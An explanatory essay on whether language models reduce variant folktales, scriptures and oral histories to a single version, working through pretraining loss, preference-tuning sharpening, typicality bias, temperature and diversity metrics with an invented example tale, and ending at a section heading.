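# Do language models reduce variant traditions to a single version? Evidence from folklore, scripture and oral history

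## Variants, dominant versions and the ways a model can lose them

Folktales, scriptures and memories of past events usually survive in several versions that differ in plot, wording and meaning. Folklorists call one recorded version of such a tale, text or account a variant. They group folktales that share a plot into tale types, which they number in the Aarne-Thompson-Uther (ATU) index. A motif is a smaller, recurring narrative element that a variant may have or lack. For example, a warning bird and a severed finger are motifs in ATU 955, one of the tale types that Norwegian storytellers told.

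Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from large collections of writing. People can ask them for a folktale, the meaning of a verse or a summary of testimony. If a model gives nearly everyone the same version, people may stop encountering the others. Researchers have rarely tested this on traditions, and most of what they know about variety in model output comes from studies of fiction, facts and opinions. Any test also has to account for how people narrowed traditions long before computers existed.

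### Why traditions exist in variants

The Ramayana, the story of Prince Rama and the abduction of his wife Sita by Ravana, shows how far variants can diverge. The poet and folklorist A. K. Ramanujan collected examples for a 1987 conference. *Three Hundred Ramayanas* (Ramanujan, 1991) takes the number in its title from an earlier scholar's count of the tellings. Ramanujan put the number in Sanskrit alone at more than twenty-five.

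Tellings of the Ramayana differ even in central parts of the story. In Valmiki's Sanskrit poem, the earliest and most prestigious telling, Ravana is a demon and Rama kills him. In the Jain poet Vimalasuri's version, Ravana is a noble and learned man ruined by a single passion, and Rama's brother Lakshmana kills him because Rama has advanced too far spiritually to take a life. In a telling sung by a Kannada bard, Ravana becomes pregnant and gives birth to Sita by sneezing. In Kannada, *sita* means "he sneezed", whereas Sanskrit authors connect the name with the furrow in which a king found her. Some tellings end with the coronation of Rama and Sita, while others continue until Rama banishes Sita and the earth swallows her.

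Variants arise for several reasons, and the reason affects what a reader loses when one disappears. Some dispute other versions, as when Vimalasuri set out to correct what Jains saw as Hindu slanders against Ravana. Others adapt the story to local customs, as when a Bengali poet gave Rama a Bengali wedding with Bengali food. Ramanujan observed that even when two poets keep the same events in the same order, tone and detail can change what the story means. In Valmiki's version, Ahalya, a sage's wife who sleeps with the god Indra, must live unseen on nothing but air. In Kampan's twelfth-century Tamil version, she turns to stone until the dust of Rama's feet revives her, and the scene becomes a picture of the soul waking to God.

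Performance also creates variation. Milman Parry and Albert Lord studied epic singers in Yugoslavia who could not read, and found that they composed each song as they sang it, out of stock phrases and scenes. Varshney (2025), in *An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era*, reprints Lord's account beside comments on language models. The Finnish folklorist Lauri Honko built on Parry and Lord's work. In *The Quest for Oral Text* (Folklore Fellows, 1996), Honko noted that an oral epic has no master version and doubted that scholars should arrange performances in a family tree, like copies of a manuscript. Honko instead proposed a "pool of tradition", which Hakamies (2014), in *Innovations in Epic Studies by Lauri Honko*, explains as a community's store of all the elements of a tradition, from which each singer chooses. Honko's main example was the Siri epic of southern India.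 Its longest version took seven days to sing, and nobody ever performed it straight through.

Oral history is recorded testimony about events that the speakers or their community lived through. It varies for simpler reasons. Two survivors of a flood may have seen different parts of it, and one survivor may describe it differently to a grandchild than to an interviewer. These variants can be the only evidence that people disagree about what happened.

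Ramanujan preferred "tellings" to "variants" because "variant" suggests an original from which the others depart. His caution is sound, but one can use "variant" neutrally, for any one of several recorded versions.

### One text from thousands of manuscripts

Textual scholars have tried to reconstruct earlier texts from these variants. According to the introduction to the Clay Sanskrit Library's *Ramáyana Book I*, Valmiki's poem alone survives in several thousand complete and partial manuscripts. They fall into southern, northeastern and northwestern groups, and about a third of the text in each group appears in neither of the others. Editors at the Oriental Institute in Baroda produced a critical edition, a single text that scholars reconstruct by comparing manuscripts and judging which readings are oldest. According to their foreword, which the bookseller Exotic India reproduces, the project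 ran from 1951 to 1975. Exotic India's *Valmiki Ramayana Critical Edition* records that the editors collated 86 manuscripts for the first of seven volumes and selected 37.

Scholars disagree about whether the manuscripts of the Ramayana descend from one original. The Clay Sanskrit Library introduction defends a more or less unitary source and stresses that the main outline of the story hardly varies between the manuscript groups. Albrecht Weber argued in 1870 that there were as many Ramayanas as manuscripts. Lord held that nobody can trace an oral song back through generations of singers to a first performance. The translators reply that reciters of the Ramayana may have learned from the priests who memorised the Vedas, so findings about Slavic singers do not necessarily apply to them.

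The same introduction gives an example of why the most common version may not be the most authentic. A hymn in which the god Brahma tells Rama that he is Vishnu appears in all the manuscript groups with remarkably few differences. The translators take this uniformity as a sign that the hymn is a late sectarian passage that scribes everywhere accepted. Their reading fits the history in Evans's *A Structural Comparison of Indian Epics* (2026), in which Rama changed over the centuries from a moral hero to a regal one, then to an incarnation of Vishnu, and eventually to God in his own right.

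A critical edition also narrows a tradition, but its editors print the passages they reject in an apparatus, where readers can find them. A chatbot's answer normally doesn't list the versions it leaves out.

### How print narrowed the fairy tale

Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm published their *Kinder- und Hausmärchen* (*Nursery and Household Tales*) in 1812 and 1815. In *The Grimmification of Narrative Tradition*, the folklorist Ulrich Marzolph asks whether the book's fame impoverished the storytelling it came from. Under this hypothesis, which he calls "Grimmification", storytellers came to retell the printed Grimm text, and independent variants fell out of use.

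Marzolph's evidence comes from the *Enzyklopädie des Märchens*, a German reference work with an entry on each major tale type. Few entries discuss how the tales that collectors heard from storytellers relate to the Grimm text, but most of those that do report that the oral tales depend on it. Marzolph lists nineteen examples. All the oral versions of ATU 1130, *Counting Out Pay*, derive from the Grimms. Oral versions of *Little Red Riding Hood* (ATU 333) follow either the Grimms or the French author Charles Perrault, and small details show which. The few German oral variants of *Rapunzel* (ATU 310) closely resemble the Grimm text, but the Italian writer Giambattista Basile's version dominates internationally. A dominant version is thus the variant that people most often find in print, or now online, whatever its standing within the tradition.

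Other evidence suggests that the Grimms' book had less influence on oral storytelling. Only a few oral versions of ATU 451, *The Maiden Who Seeks Her Brothers*, can be traced to it with certainty. Collectors found so few oral versions of *Sleeping Beauty* (ATU 410) that one scholar inferred the book's influence on living storytelling was fairly weak. The first edition sold poorly, and large sales came only after the copyright expired in 1893, so any strong effect should appear mainly in twentieth-century tales. Marzolph adds that storytellers who started from a Grimm text often reworked it freely, in which case the book also gave them new material.

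This evidence is secondary. Collectors recorded most oral tales after the Grimms, and largely because of them, so the record of earlier storytelling is thin, and no later survey can fill that gap. The evidence supports a marked narrowing in particular tale types, but not a uniform one across the tradition.

*The Thousand and One Nights* is a clearer case. Antoine Galland, who translated the Arabic collection into French in the early eighteenth century, added *Aladdin* and *Ali Baba*, which he had heard from the Syrian storyteller Hanna Diyab. Neither tale was in the Arabic collection, but both came to represent it. Marzolph writes that every version of them that collectors later recorded from European storytellers is a retelling of the book. Meanwhile, the many anonymous Arabic collections that the *Nights* had drawn on fell into obscurity.

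A language model that tells *Counting Out Pay* only as the Grimms told it may be reproducing the written record accurately. To show that the model itself narrowed the tradition, a researcher has to compare its output with its training text, or a close substitute, as well as with the recorded tradition.

New datasets can pass on an earlier narrowing of a tradition in the same way. *IWLV-Ramayana* (Sumesh VP, 2026) describes the Ramayana as a constellation of regional traditions, but every language layer in its machine-readable corpus follows Valmiki. The Tamil layer, still in production, will be a new translation of the Sanskrit poem rather than Kampan's telling. This design suits the corpus's purpose of matching chapters across languages, but it would give a model trained on the finished corpus a single telling in nine languages.

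### From training text to answer

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage can make a variant less likely to appear in the chatbot's answers. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts it to make its predictions more accurate. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that this procedure encourages a model to learn the distribution of language in its training population. How often a variant occurs in the text therefore affects what the model learns.

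In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing a document. When an example request asks for *Cinderella*, the answer will usually contain only one version of the tale.

In preference tuning, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by training a second model, the reward model, to predict the human judgements, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons directly. Sorensen and colleagues object that such methods assume an "average" preference and treat disagreement between people as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) likewise warns that RLHF may encode a consensus set of values. Both works are about values, so they leave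 open whether raters also favour the familiar version of a tale.

When a user asks for a story, the system samples each token, which means drawing it at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the system favours the most likely tokens. Suppose that after the words "the river" a model gives "forgave" a probability of 80 percent and "drowned" 20 percent. At a temperature of 1, the system picks "drowned" 20 percent of the time. At 0.5 it does so about 6 percent of the time, and at 0 it never does.

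A model may omit a variant because the training text didn't include it, because later training made it improbable, or because sampling happened to produce another version. In the last two cases, a better question can sometimes still get the model to produce it.

### Four outcomes that "averaging" confuses

Critics sometimes say that language models "average" a tradition, but the word can refer to at least four different results. An invented tale, *The Silver Comb*, helps distinguish them. In the tale, a girl borrows a comb and does not return it. In this example, collectors wrote the tale down 100 times in five places, and schoolbooks print the version from the mill villages.

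| Where people tell it | What happens | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Mill villages | The river spirit who owns the comb forgives her, and she marries | 50 |
| Upper valley | The river spirit drowns her brother | 20 |
| Fishing coast | She breaks the comb, and the fish leave for good | 15 |
| Estate farms | The comb is the landlord's, and he has her whipped; there is no spirit | 10 |
| The island | She turns into the river | 5 |

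The first way a model can lose variants is by choosing the dominant version. In a hypothetical test, twenty users ask for *The Silver Comb* and all twenty read that the river forgave the girl. Each answer faithfully reproduces a real variant, so the loss can be seen only by comparing many answers.

Blending joins elements of different variants into a version that no source attests. In an invented example, a model writes, "The landlord had her whipped, and that night the river drowned her brother and forgave her." In a passage that Varshney reprints, Lord says that a singer who has heard differing versions may also make a composite of them, and he regards this as consistent with tradition. But a reader may mistake a model's composite for a version that some community tells. Where one variant was meant to contradict another, as Vimalasuri's account of Ravana was meant to contradict Valmiki's,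 a blend also removes the disagreement between them.

Omission means giving one version, dominant or not, without saying that others exist. Another invented answer reads, "The girl became the river, and that is the story of the silver comb." It keeps the island's rare ending, but the reader has no reason to suspect that there are four more. A model can also choose the dominant version without omitting all the others, for example by telling the schoolbook version and adding that the upper valley tells a darker one.

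Smoothing changes a story's tone or conflict but keeps its plot. Suppose the upper-valley storyteller ends with the mother cursing her daughter at the water's edge, but a model's version ends, "The river took her brother, and in time the family found peace." The brother still drowns, so a checklist of motifs might show no change, even though the mother no longer blames her daughter. In the Ramayana corpus, a language model drafts the new translations and human editors revise them. Sumesh VP acknowledges a related risk there, that the drafts may regularise culturally specific expressions.

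### What pluralism would require of an answer

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic about values and perspectives. Applying their definitions to a tale requires replacing their population of people with a reference distribution, which is a set of variants and a weight for each.

Overton pluralism requires one answer to present the whole range of reasonable positions. It is named after the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A reply about *The Silver Comb* would describe all five versions and where people tell each one. Somebody must first decide which answers to include, which is easier where a tradition has settled the matter itself, as with the four Sunni schools of law, than for a folktale that one collector heard once. Giving a version with five recordings as much space as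 one with fifty could also create a false balance, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each answer. This kind of pluralism has been studied the least. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found four that met their criteria for it.

Under steerable pluralism, a model faithfully follows a particular perspective on request. A user who asks for the estate-farm version should get the landlord and the whipping, with no river spirit. The model fails if it cannot produce that variant, or if it adds the spirit because most other versions have one. It can also fail by caricature, such as adding clichés about poor farmers. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can oversimplify the groups they name. The user also has to know that an estate-farm version exists before asking for it.

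Distributional pluralism concerns many answers taken together. Across 100 separate requests, about 50 should end with the forgiving river, 20 with the drowned brother, and so on down to 5 with the island's ending. A researcher could quantify any mismatch with a distance measure. If the recorded communities all told the tale alike, a model that always gave that version would meet the standard. But no single reply has to mention the other variants, so a model could meet the standard exactly and still commit omission every time.

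A version's share depends heavily on the weighting. Counting recordings gives the forgiving river 50 percent. Counting printed copies would raise its share because of the schoolbooks, and weighting communities equally would lower it to 20 percent. Sorensen and colleagues concede that frequency data may not exist for many open-ended questions. Wu and Bodhwani add that a perfect overall match can hide errors about groups. In their hypothetical case, two groups of equal size choose an option 80 and 20 percent of the time, and a model that swaps the groups still reproduces the overall figure of 50 percent. Similarly, a model could give all five versions of *The Silver Comb* in the right proportions but wrongly attribute the landlord's whip to the island.

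## What the training objectives predict about rare versions

A training objective is the quantity that an algorithm maximises or minimises as it adjusts a model. The probabilities that would give the best possible score show where training pushes a model, even if no real model reaches them. Pretraining pushes toward the frequencies of the training text, so a variant that makes up a tenth of the tellings there should make up a tenth of the model's tellings. Preference tuning often pushes toward a much narrower distribution. Researchers derived and tested these results using survey answers, code, chat replies and artificial languages, so applying them to folktales or scripture is an inference.

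### Pretraining copies frequencies

During pretraining the algorithm minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y) over the training texts, where q(y) is the probability that the model gives to text y. If p(y) is the text's share of the training data, the average splits into two parts:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first part, the entropy, depends only on the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so a model reaches the lowest possible loss by matching the data's frequencies exactly.

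A tale might have three variants that make up 70, 20 and 10 percent of its tellings in the training text. If each variant is simplified to one fixed text, a model that reproduces these shares has an average loss of 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that gives the variants probabilities of 90, 7 and 3 percent has a higher loss, 0.96 nats, and a model that gives the third variant zero probability has an infinite loss.

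In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) turned this argument into a limit on how much variety a model can lose. They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. For the three variants it is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.54. They proved that the model's collision probability cannot differ from the data's by more than the square root of KL(p ‖ q). A model close to the lowest possible loss therefore cannot be much less or much more varied than its training text.

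Models trained on limited data can be either too repetitive or too varied, and Skobelev and colleagues saw both results when they trained small models on two artificial languages. They also fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on answers to three large social surveys, using the same loss function as pretraining. Before this fine-tuning, three of the four had median collision probabilities (the chance that two answers match) 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the survey respondents. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level.

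This protection is weak for very rare variants. If a variant has a 1 percent share and the model gives it 0.1 percent, the average loss rises by only 0.014 nats per telling, and the collision probability rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. By comparison, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reports a loss of about two nats per token when one base model read short stories by another, or some 400 nats for a 200-token story. A developer watching the loss or the collision probability would hardly notice that the variant had become ten times rarer.

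### What distorts the frequencies

A model that copies its training text perfectly also copies that text's imbalances. In the invented tale *The Silver Comb*, the forgiving river appears in 50 of 100 recordings and the island's ending in 5. Suppose all the recordings are online, along with 900 web pages that copy the schoolbook version, which also has the forgiving river. The forgiving river then appears in 95 percent of the tellings and the island's ending in 0.5 percent. If the recordings had stayed in a paper archive, the training text would have included only the schoolbook version.

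Developers usually remove duplicate text before training, which would help here. Keeping only one copy of the schoolbook page brings the forgiving river back to about 50 percent. But software that also removes near-duplicates may delete a recording that differs from another only in its last few lines, even if those lines distinguish the two variants. Quality filters may also delete a transcript in dialect, full of repetitions and scanning errors, because it can resemble the poor text they are meant to remove. The net effect on a tradition depends on the particular filters and can't be determined from the loss function.

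Limited capacity also matters, because a model cannot store every detail of its training text and lowers its average loss most by learning patterns that recur. It might learn from many tales that river spirits punish thieves, but not which punishment belongs to the upper valley. If asked for that variant, it would fill the gap with a common motif, which would produce blending instead of omission. The artificial languages do not test this, because in one of the two experiments Skobelev and colleagues deliberately chose a language that their model could represent exactly. They also cite earlier findings that models trained on the output of other models lose rare cases, a growing concern as more online text comes from chatbots.

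### The target of preference tuning

Preference tuning replaces the target. Developers fit a reward r(y) to the raters' choices, normally with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the odds that raters prefer answer a to answer b are exp(r(a) − r(b)). They then look for the probabilities π that maximise

average of r(y) under π − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model that tuning starts from, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL term penalises departures from it, which helps to keep the text coherent, and β sets the size of the penalty. The result depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

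The best solution follows from rearranging this expression. Written out, the objective is the average under π of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Now define

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the optimum. DPO has the same optimum.

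In a comparison of two answers Z cancels, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out:

π_opt(a)/π_opt(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

A rare variant's odds after preference tuning thus depend on its odds in the reference model and on the reward gap divided by β. If supervised fine-tuning has already made the variant improbable, preference tuning starts from those low odds.

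### When raters favour familiar text

Raters may reward an answer partly because it reads like text they have met before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The first term stands for the answer's real usefulness. The second rises with the probability that the reference model gives to the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The number α expresses how strongly raters favour typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

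π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and drops out. What remains is the reference distribution raised to a power above one, which is sharpening.

Suppose α equals β, so the power is 2. Squaring the three variants' probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54. Dividing each square by that total gives new probabilities of 90.7, 7.4 and 1.9 percent. The dominant version goes from seven times as likely as the rarest to 49 times as likely, even though no rater thought it was the better tale.

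To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation above average in typicality was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than one a standard deviation below. In four further datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. However, GPT-4 rather than people supplied the judgements in one of these datasets, and most of the four had no correctness ratings, so the typical answers may simply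 have been better.

These figures are evidence of a preference for typical text, but they can't be put straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while their derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the formula as written gives a power of 6.7, which would reduce the 20 percent variant to about one telling in 4,400. If raters respond to the average per token instead, the power for answers of 300 tokens is 1 + α/(300β), or about 1.02, which would barely change the shares of the three variants.

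The bias could still matter under the second reading, because tellings differ in how predictable their wording is. A telling whose average log-probability is 0.3 nats per token higher would receive about 0.17 more reward, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by 5.5. This would favour a schoolbook text that the model has memorised from hundreds of copies. It would also favour a rare variant retold in plain modern prose, while a dominant version in archaic language could become less likely.

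Correctness ratings also don't measure other qualities, such as clarity and organisation. Raters may prefer a typical answer to an equally correct but unusual one because it is clearer or better organised, which is not a bias toward familiarity.

The evidence for a typicality bias is weaker for stories than for chat answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of small open models through training and had each model judge which of two short stories was better, with length held fixed. The OLMo-2 models slightly favoured the more predictable story, by about 2.6 percentage points on an average pair for the base model. The Zephyr models, if anything, favoured the less predictable one. Further training hardly changed either preference, although it made the models' own stories more predictable. The judges were models with seven billion parameters, so the result does not settle how people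 choose. But it gives developers who use a model's verdicts as the reward little reason to expect a strong typicality bias in story judgements.

*OffsetBias* (2024) offers contrary evidence on factual requests. It describes a "familiar knowledge bias", in which judge models choose commonly known material over an answer that fits the instruction more precisely. Such a judge could reward the schoolbook version of *The Silver Comb* even when the user asked for the one from the estate farms.

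### How a small majority takes nearly everything

Sharpening does not require typicality bias. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, considered two answers and a group of raters of whom a share p prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). In the optimum, the odds of the first answer are then

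π_ref(first)/π_ref(second) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Developers reportedly tend to set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent, 1/β, lies between 10 and 100. Suppose the reference model produces two versions equally often and 60 percent of raters prefer the first. At β = 0.1 the formula raises the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 to the tenth power, which gives about 58 to 1, so the preferred version gets 98.3 percent of the tellings. With an 80 percent majority it gets 99.9999 percent. The model would match the raters' proportions only at β = 1.

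Preference tuning need not favor the most common version. Suppose the reference model tells three variants 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and 60 percent of raters prefer the rarest to either of the others. Tuning at β = 0.1 would raise the rarest variant's share to about 86 percent. Even a 55 percent preference would be enough to bring it level with the most common variant. Preference tuning can therefore make a model's tellings less varied while moving them away from the version that prevails in print.

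*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different problem, which remains even when β is 1 and the reward model describes the raters perfectly. At the optimum, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. The trained model therefore reproduces the raters' preferences only if the reference model gives both versions equal probability. If the reference model favours one version by 99 to 1 and 80 percent of raters prefer the other, the second version ends up with about 4 percent. As the reference model's share for one version approaches 100 percent, the raters' preferences stop affecting the result, an extreme that Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

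Such lopsided starting points were common in their experiments, which drew two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B. The reference model often gave one of the two nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. Length may explain part of this, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. The experiment shows huge differences in probability between particular texts, but two texts can differ that much and still tell the same version of a tale.

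At β = 0.01, a slight majority among raters can override almost any initial distribution of versions in the reference model, while at β = 1 the reference model's imbalance persists. Neither setting generally reproduces how often each version occurs in a tradition.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude more broadly that a model can lose variety because training succeeded, since the usual objective is best met by concentrating probability on a few answers. They give two reasons. First, the odds between two answers grow exponentially with the gap in their rewards. If the answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Second, if two answers earn the same reward, tuning leaves their relative odds unchanged at every β, so a rare answer remains less likely than an equally good common one.

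Whether the second case counts as collapse depends on the standard. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to have a high probability, so a model that still produces the variants 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time fails their standard. The same model satisfies distributional pluralism if those are the shares in the reference distribution.

Researchers also disagree about the role of the KL penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), a paper on training with automatically checked answers, links the loss of variety to the standard form of the penalty and recommends other measures of distance. By contrast, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that either direction of the KL divergence can produce varied or concentrated targets, depending mainly on β, the rewards and the reference model. Xiao and colleagues likewise proved that a broad family of alternative penalties leaves the reference model's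 bias in place.

These results all describe where training ends up. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) examines how the probabilities of different answers change during training. In the paper's simplified setting without a KL penalty, each update to an answer is proportional to its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model tells the dominant version 50 percent of the time, a rare version 10 percent of the time, and gives faulty answers the other 40 percent. Both versions earn a reward of 1 and faulty answers earn 0, so both versions have an advantage of 0.4. The dominant version's update is still five times as large because the model tells it five times as often, so its lead over the rare version grows.

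In Sinha and colleagues' equation, if every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the answers' probabilities don't change. This is an exception to their conclusion that collapse is unavoidable even between equally good answers. In the example, the drift also slows as the faulty answers disappear. A KL penalty counteracts the drift, so how much a real model drifts depends on the penalty's weight, β, and on when developers stop training.

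### Two tellings on a rater's screen

These predictions rest on assumptions about how raters choose, several of which may not hold when raters compare two tellings. Zhang's derivation assumes that the tellings are equally useful. But a rater who grew up with the schoolbook version may regard the island's ending as a mistake, or find the drowned brother too grim for a children's story. The reward gap would then come from the rater's judgement of the tale, and the dominant version could receive the higher reward even if α were zero.

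Bradley–Terry rewards also assume a stable preference that one number per answer can represent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters forced to choose when unsure may record a preference they don't hold. When answers have different strengths, raters may judge by whichever quality stands out. Someone who has never heard of *The Silver Comb* might pick the longer telling or the happier one. Purely random choices would do no harm, since they average out to equal rewards. But if a shared habit leads raters to pick one telling over another 55 percent of the time, training at β = 0.1 raises its probability from 50 to 88 percent.

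If raters firmly prefer their own community's version, the version that wins depends on which community developers recruit the most raters from. Some developers discard such disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters often disagree because of personal taste, and noted that the published HelpSteer2 dataset leaves out examples with high disagreement. If raters were split over a tale, this filtering would remove the comparison, and the reward model's scores for the two versions would depend on what it had learned from other comparisons.

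Raters may also rarely see a rare variant paired with a different one. Developers usually use the fine-tuned model to generate the answers that raters compare. If that model produces three variants 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, 54 percent of the pairs contain the same variant twice, and only 18 percent pair the rarest with another. Preference datasets cover many subjects, and most tales probably never appear in them.

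Another complication is that the formulas apply to complete texts, and a version can be told in many different texts. Suppose two versions are equally likely in the reference model, but one always appears in a schoolbook's exact words and the other appears in ten equally likely wordings, as it might from different storytellers. The schoolbook text has a probability of 50 percent, and each of the other texts has a probability of 5 percent. If the power of 2 applies to whole texts, the schoolbook version rises to 91 percent and the other falls to 9 percent. In that case, sharpening would favour a version with fixed wording over one that varies in performance, as oral traditions do.

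In several situations the same formulas predict little or no loss:

- If raters are indifferent between versions and have no typicality bias, the reference model's proportions survive at any β.
- If a user asks for a particular variant and raters know it, the faithful answer earns the higher reward. Steerable pluralism should therefore hold up better than variety in answers to an open request, unless the raters share the bias that *OffsetBias* describes.
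- If raters prefer an answer that sets out several versions, tuning concentrates probability on answers of that kind. The model would then give nearly everyone the same reply, but the reply would meet the standard of Overton pluralism.

None of these optima reduces a variant's probability to zero if the reference model could produce it and the rewards are finite. A variant with a probability of one in a billion is practically absent, but its probability may be higher under another prompt. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they ask a model for several answers with their probabilities, which can bring out answers it would otherwise seldom give.

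### Temperature sharpens again

Temperature applies the same operation when the model generates text. At temperature T, the system raises each possible token's probability to the power 1/T and renormalises. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities, just as typicality bias does when α equals β. If three variants diverge at a single word and each is fixed from there on, their shares change as follows.

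| Power | Temperature with the same effect | Most common variant | Second variant | Rarest variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 82.9% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 90.7% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.006% |

Tuning and low-temperature sampling both sharpen the distribution, and their effects compound. If tuning has squared the probabilities, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares them again, for a total power of 4, and the most common variant is produced 99.3 percent of the time.

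For longer texts the match is only approximate because temperature acts on one token at a time, which, as Slocum and colleagues explain, differs from raising the probability of a whole text to a power. In the example of the schoolbook and the ten wordings, suppose the first word decides between the two versions. Lowering the temperature leaves that choice at 50 to 50, since squaring equal probabilities keeps them equal. It then narrows the range of wordings within the second version.

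Raising the temperature is an unreliable way to undo sharpening. If the model were choosing a single word, a temperature of 2 would exactly reverse sharpening that had squared the probabilities. In running text, a higher temperature also makes unlikely tokens more probable at every step, including tokens that belong in no version of the story. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for two-sentence stories at a temperature of 1.4, one of their examples broke down into non-words and scraps of computer code.

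## Experiments that track diversity through the stages of training

The formulas for pretraining and preference tuning show which way training pushes a model, but not how much variety a real model loses or at which stage. Researchers can measure the loss by sampling many answers from checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Most companies keep their intermediate checkpoints private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes those of its Olmo 3 models along with the training data. Much of the recent evidence comes from these models.

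### Thirteen checkpoints and fifteen tasks

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model, and the other twelve descend from it by three routes:

- The three Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO followed, and then reinforcement learning in which automatic checks reward correct answers.
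- The three Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same kinds of training, but their fine-tuning examples came from a broader mix of sources, including several GPT models.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped fine-tuning and DPO. Developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories written from short prompts (the WritingPrompts dataset) and questions on contested topics (PRISM). For the Think models, the comparison covered only the final answers, not the reasoning.

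### Measuring variety in meaning

Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so wording and meaning need separate measures. For wording, Karouzos and colleagues counted distinct sequences of one to five tokens, with a correction for length. For meaning, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if the texts are unrelated. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs of answers.

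The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. Friedman and Dieng took the idea from ecology and introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022). For n answers, one puts the similarities in an n-by-n matrix, divides it by n and finds the eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The diversity score ranges from 1, when all n answers are identical, to n, when they are all completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026).

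Suppose a model tells the invented tale *The Silver Comb* 16 times. The river forgives the girl in eight tellings, and the landlord has her whipped in the other eight. If the embedding model treated tellings with the same ending as identical and the two endings as unrelated, the Vendi score would be 2. A split of 15 to 1 would score 1.26. In practice, the two groups would have some similarity because every telling has a girl who keeps a borrowed comb. If that similarity were 0.9, the even split would score only 1.22. A set of tellings can therefore have a low Vendi score even when their endings contradict each other.

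### Where the variety goes

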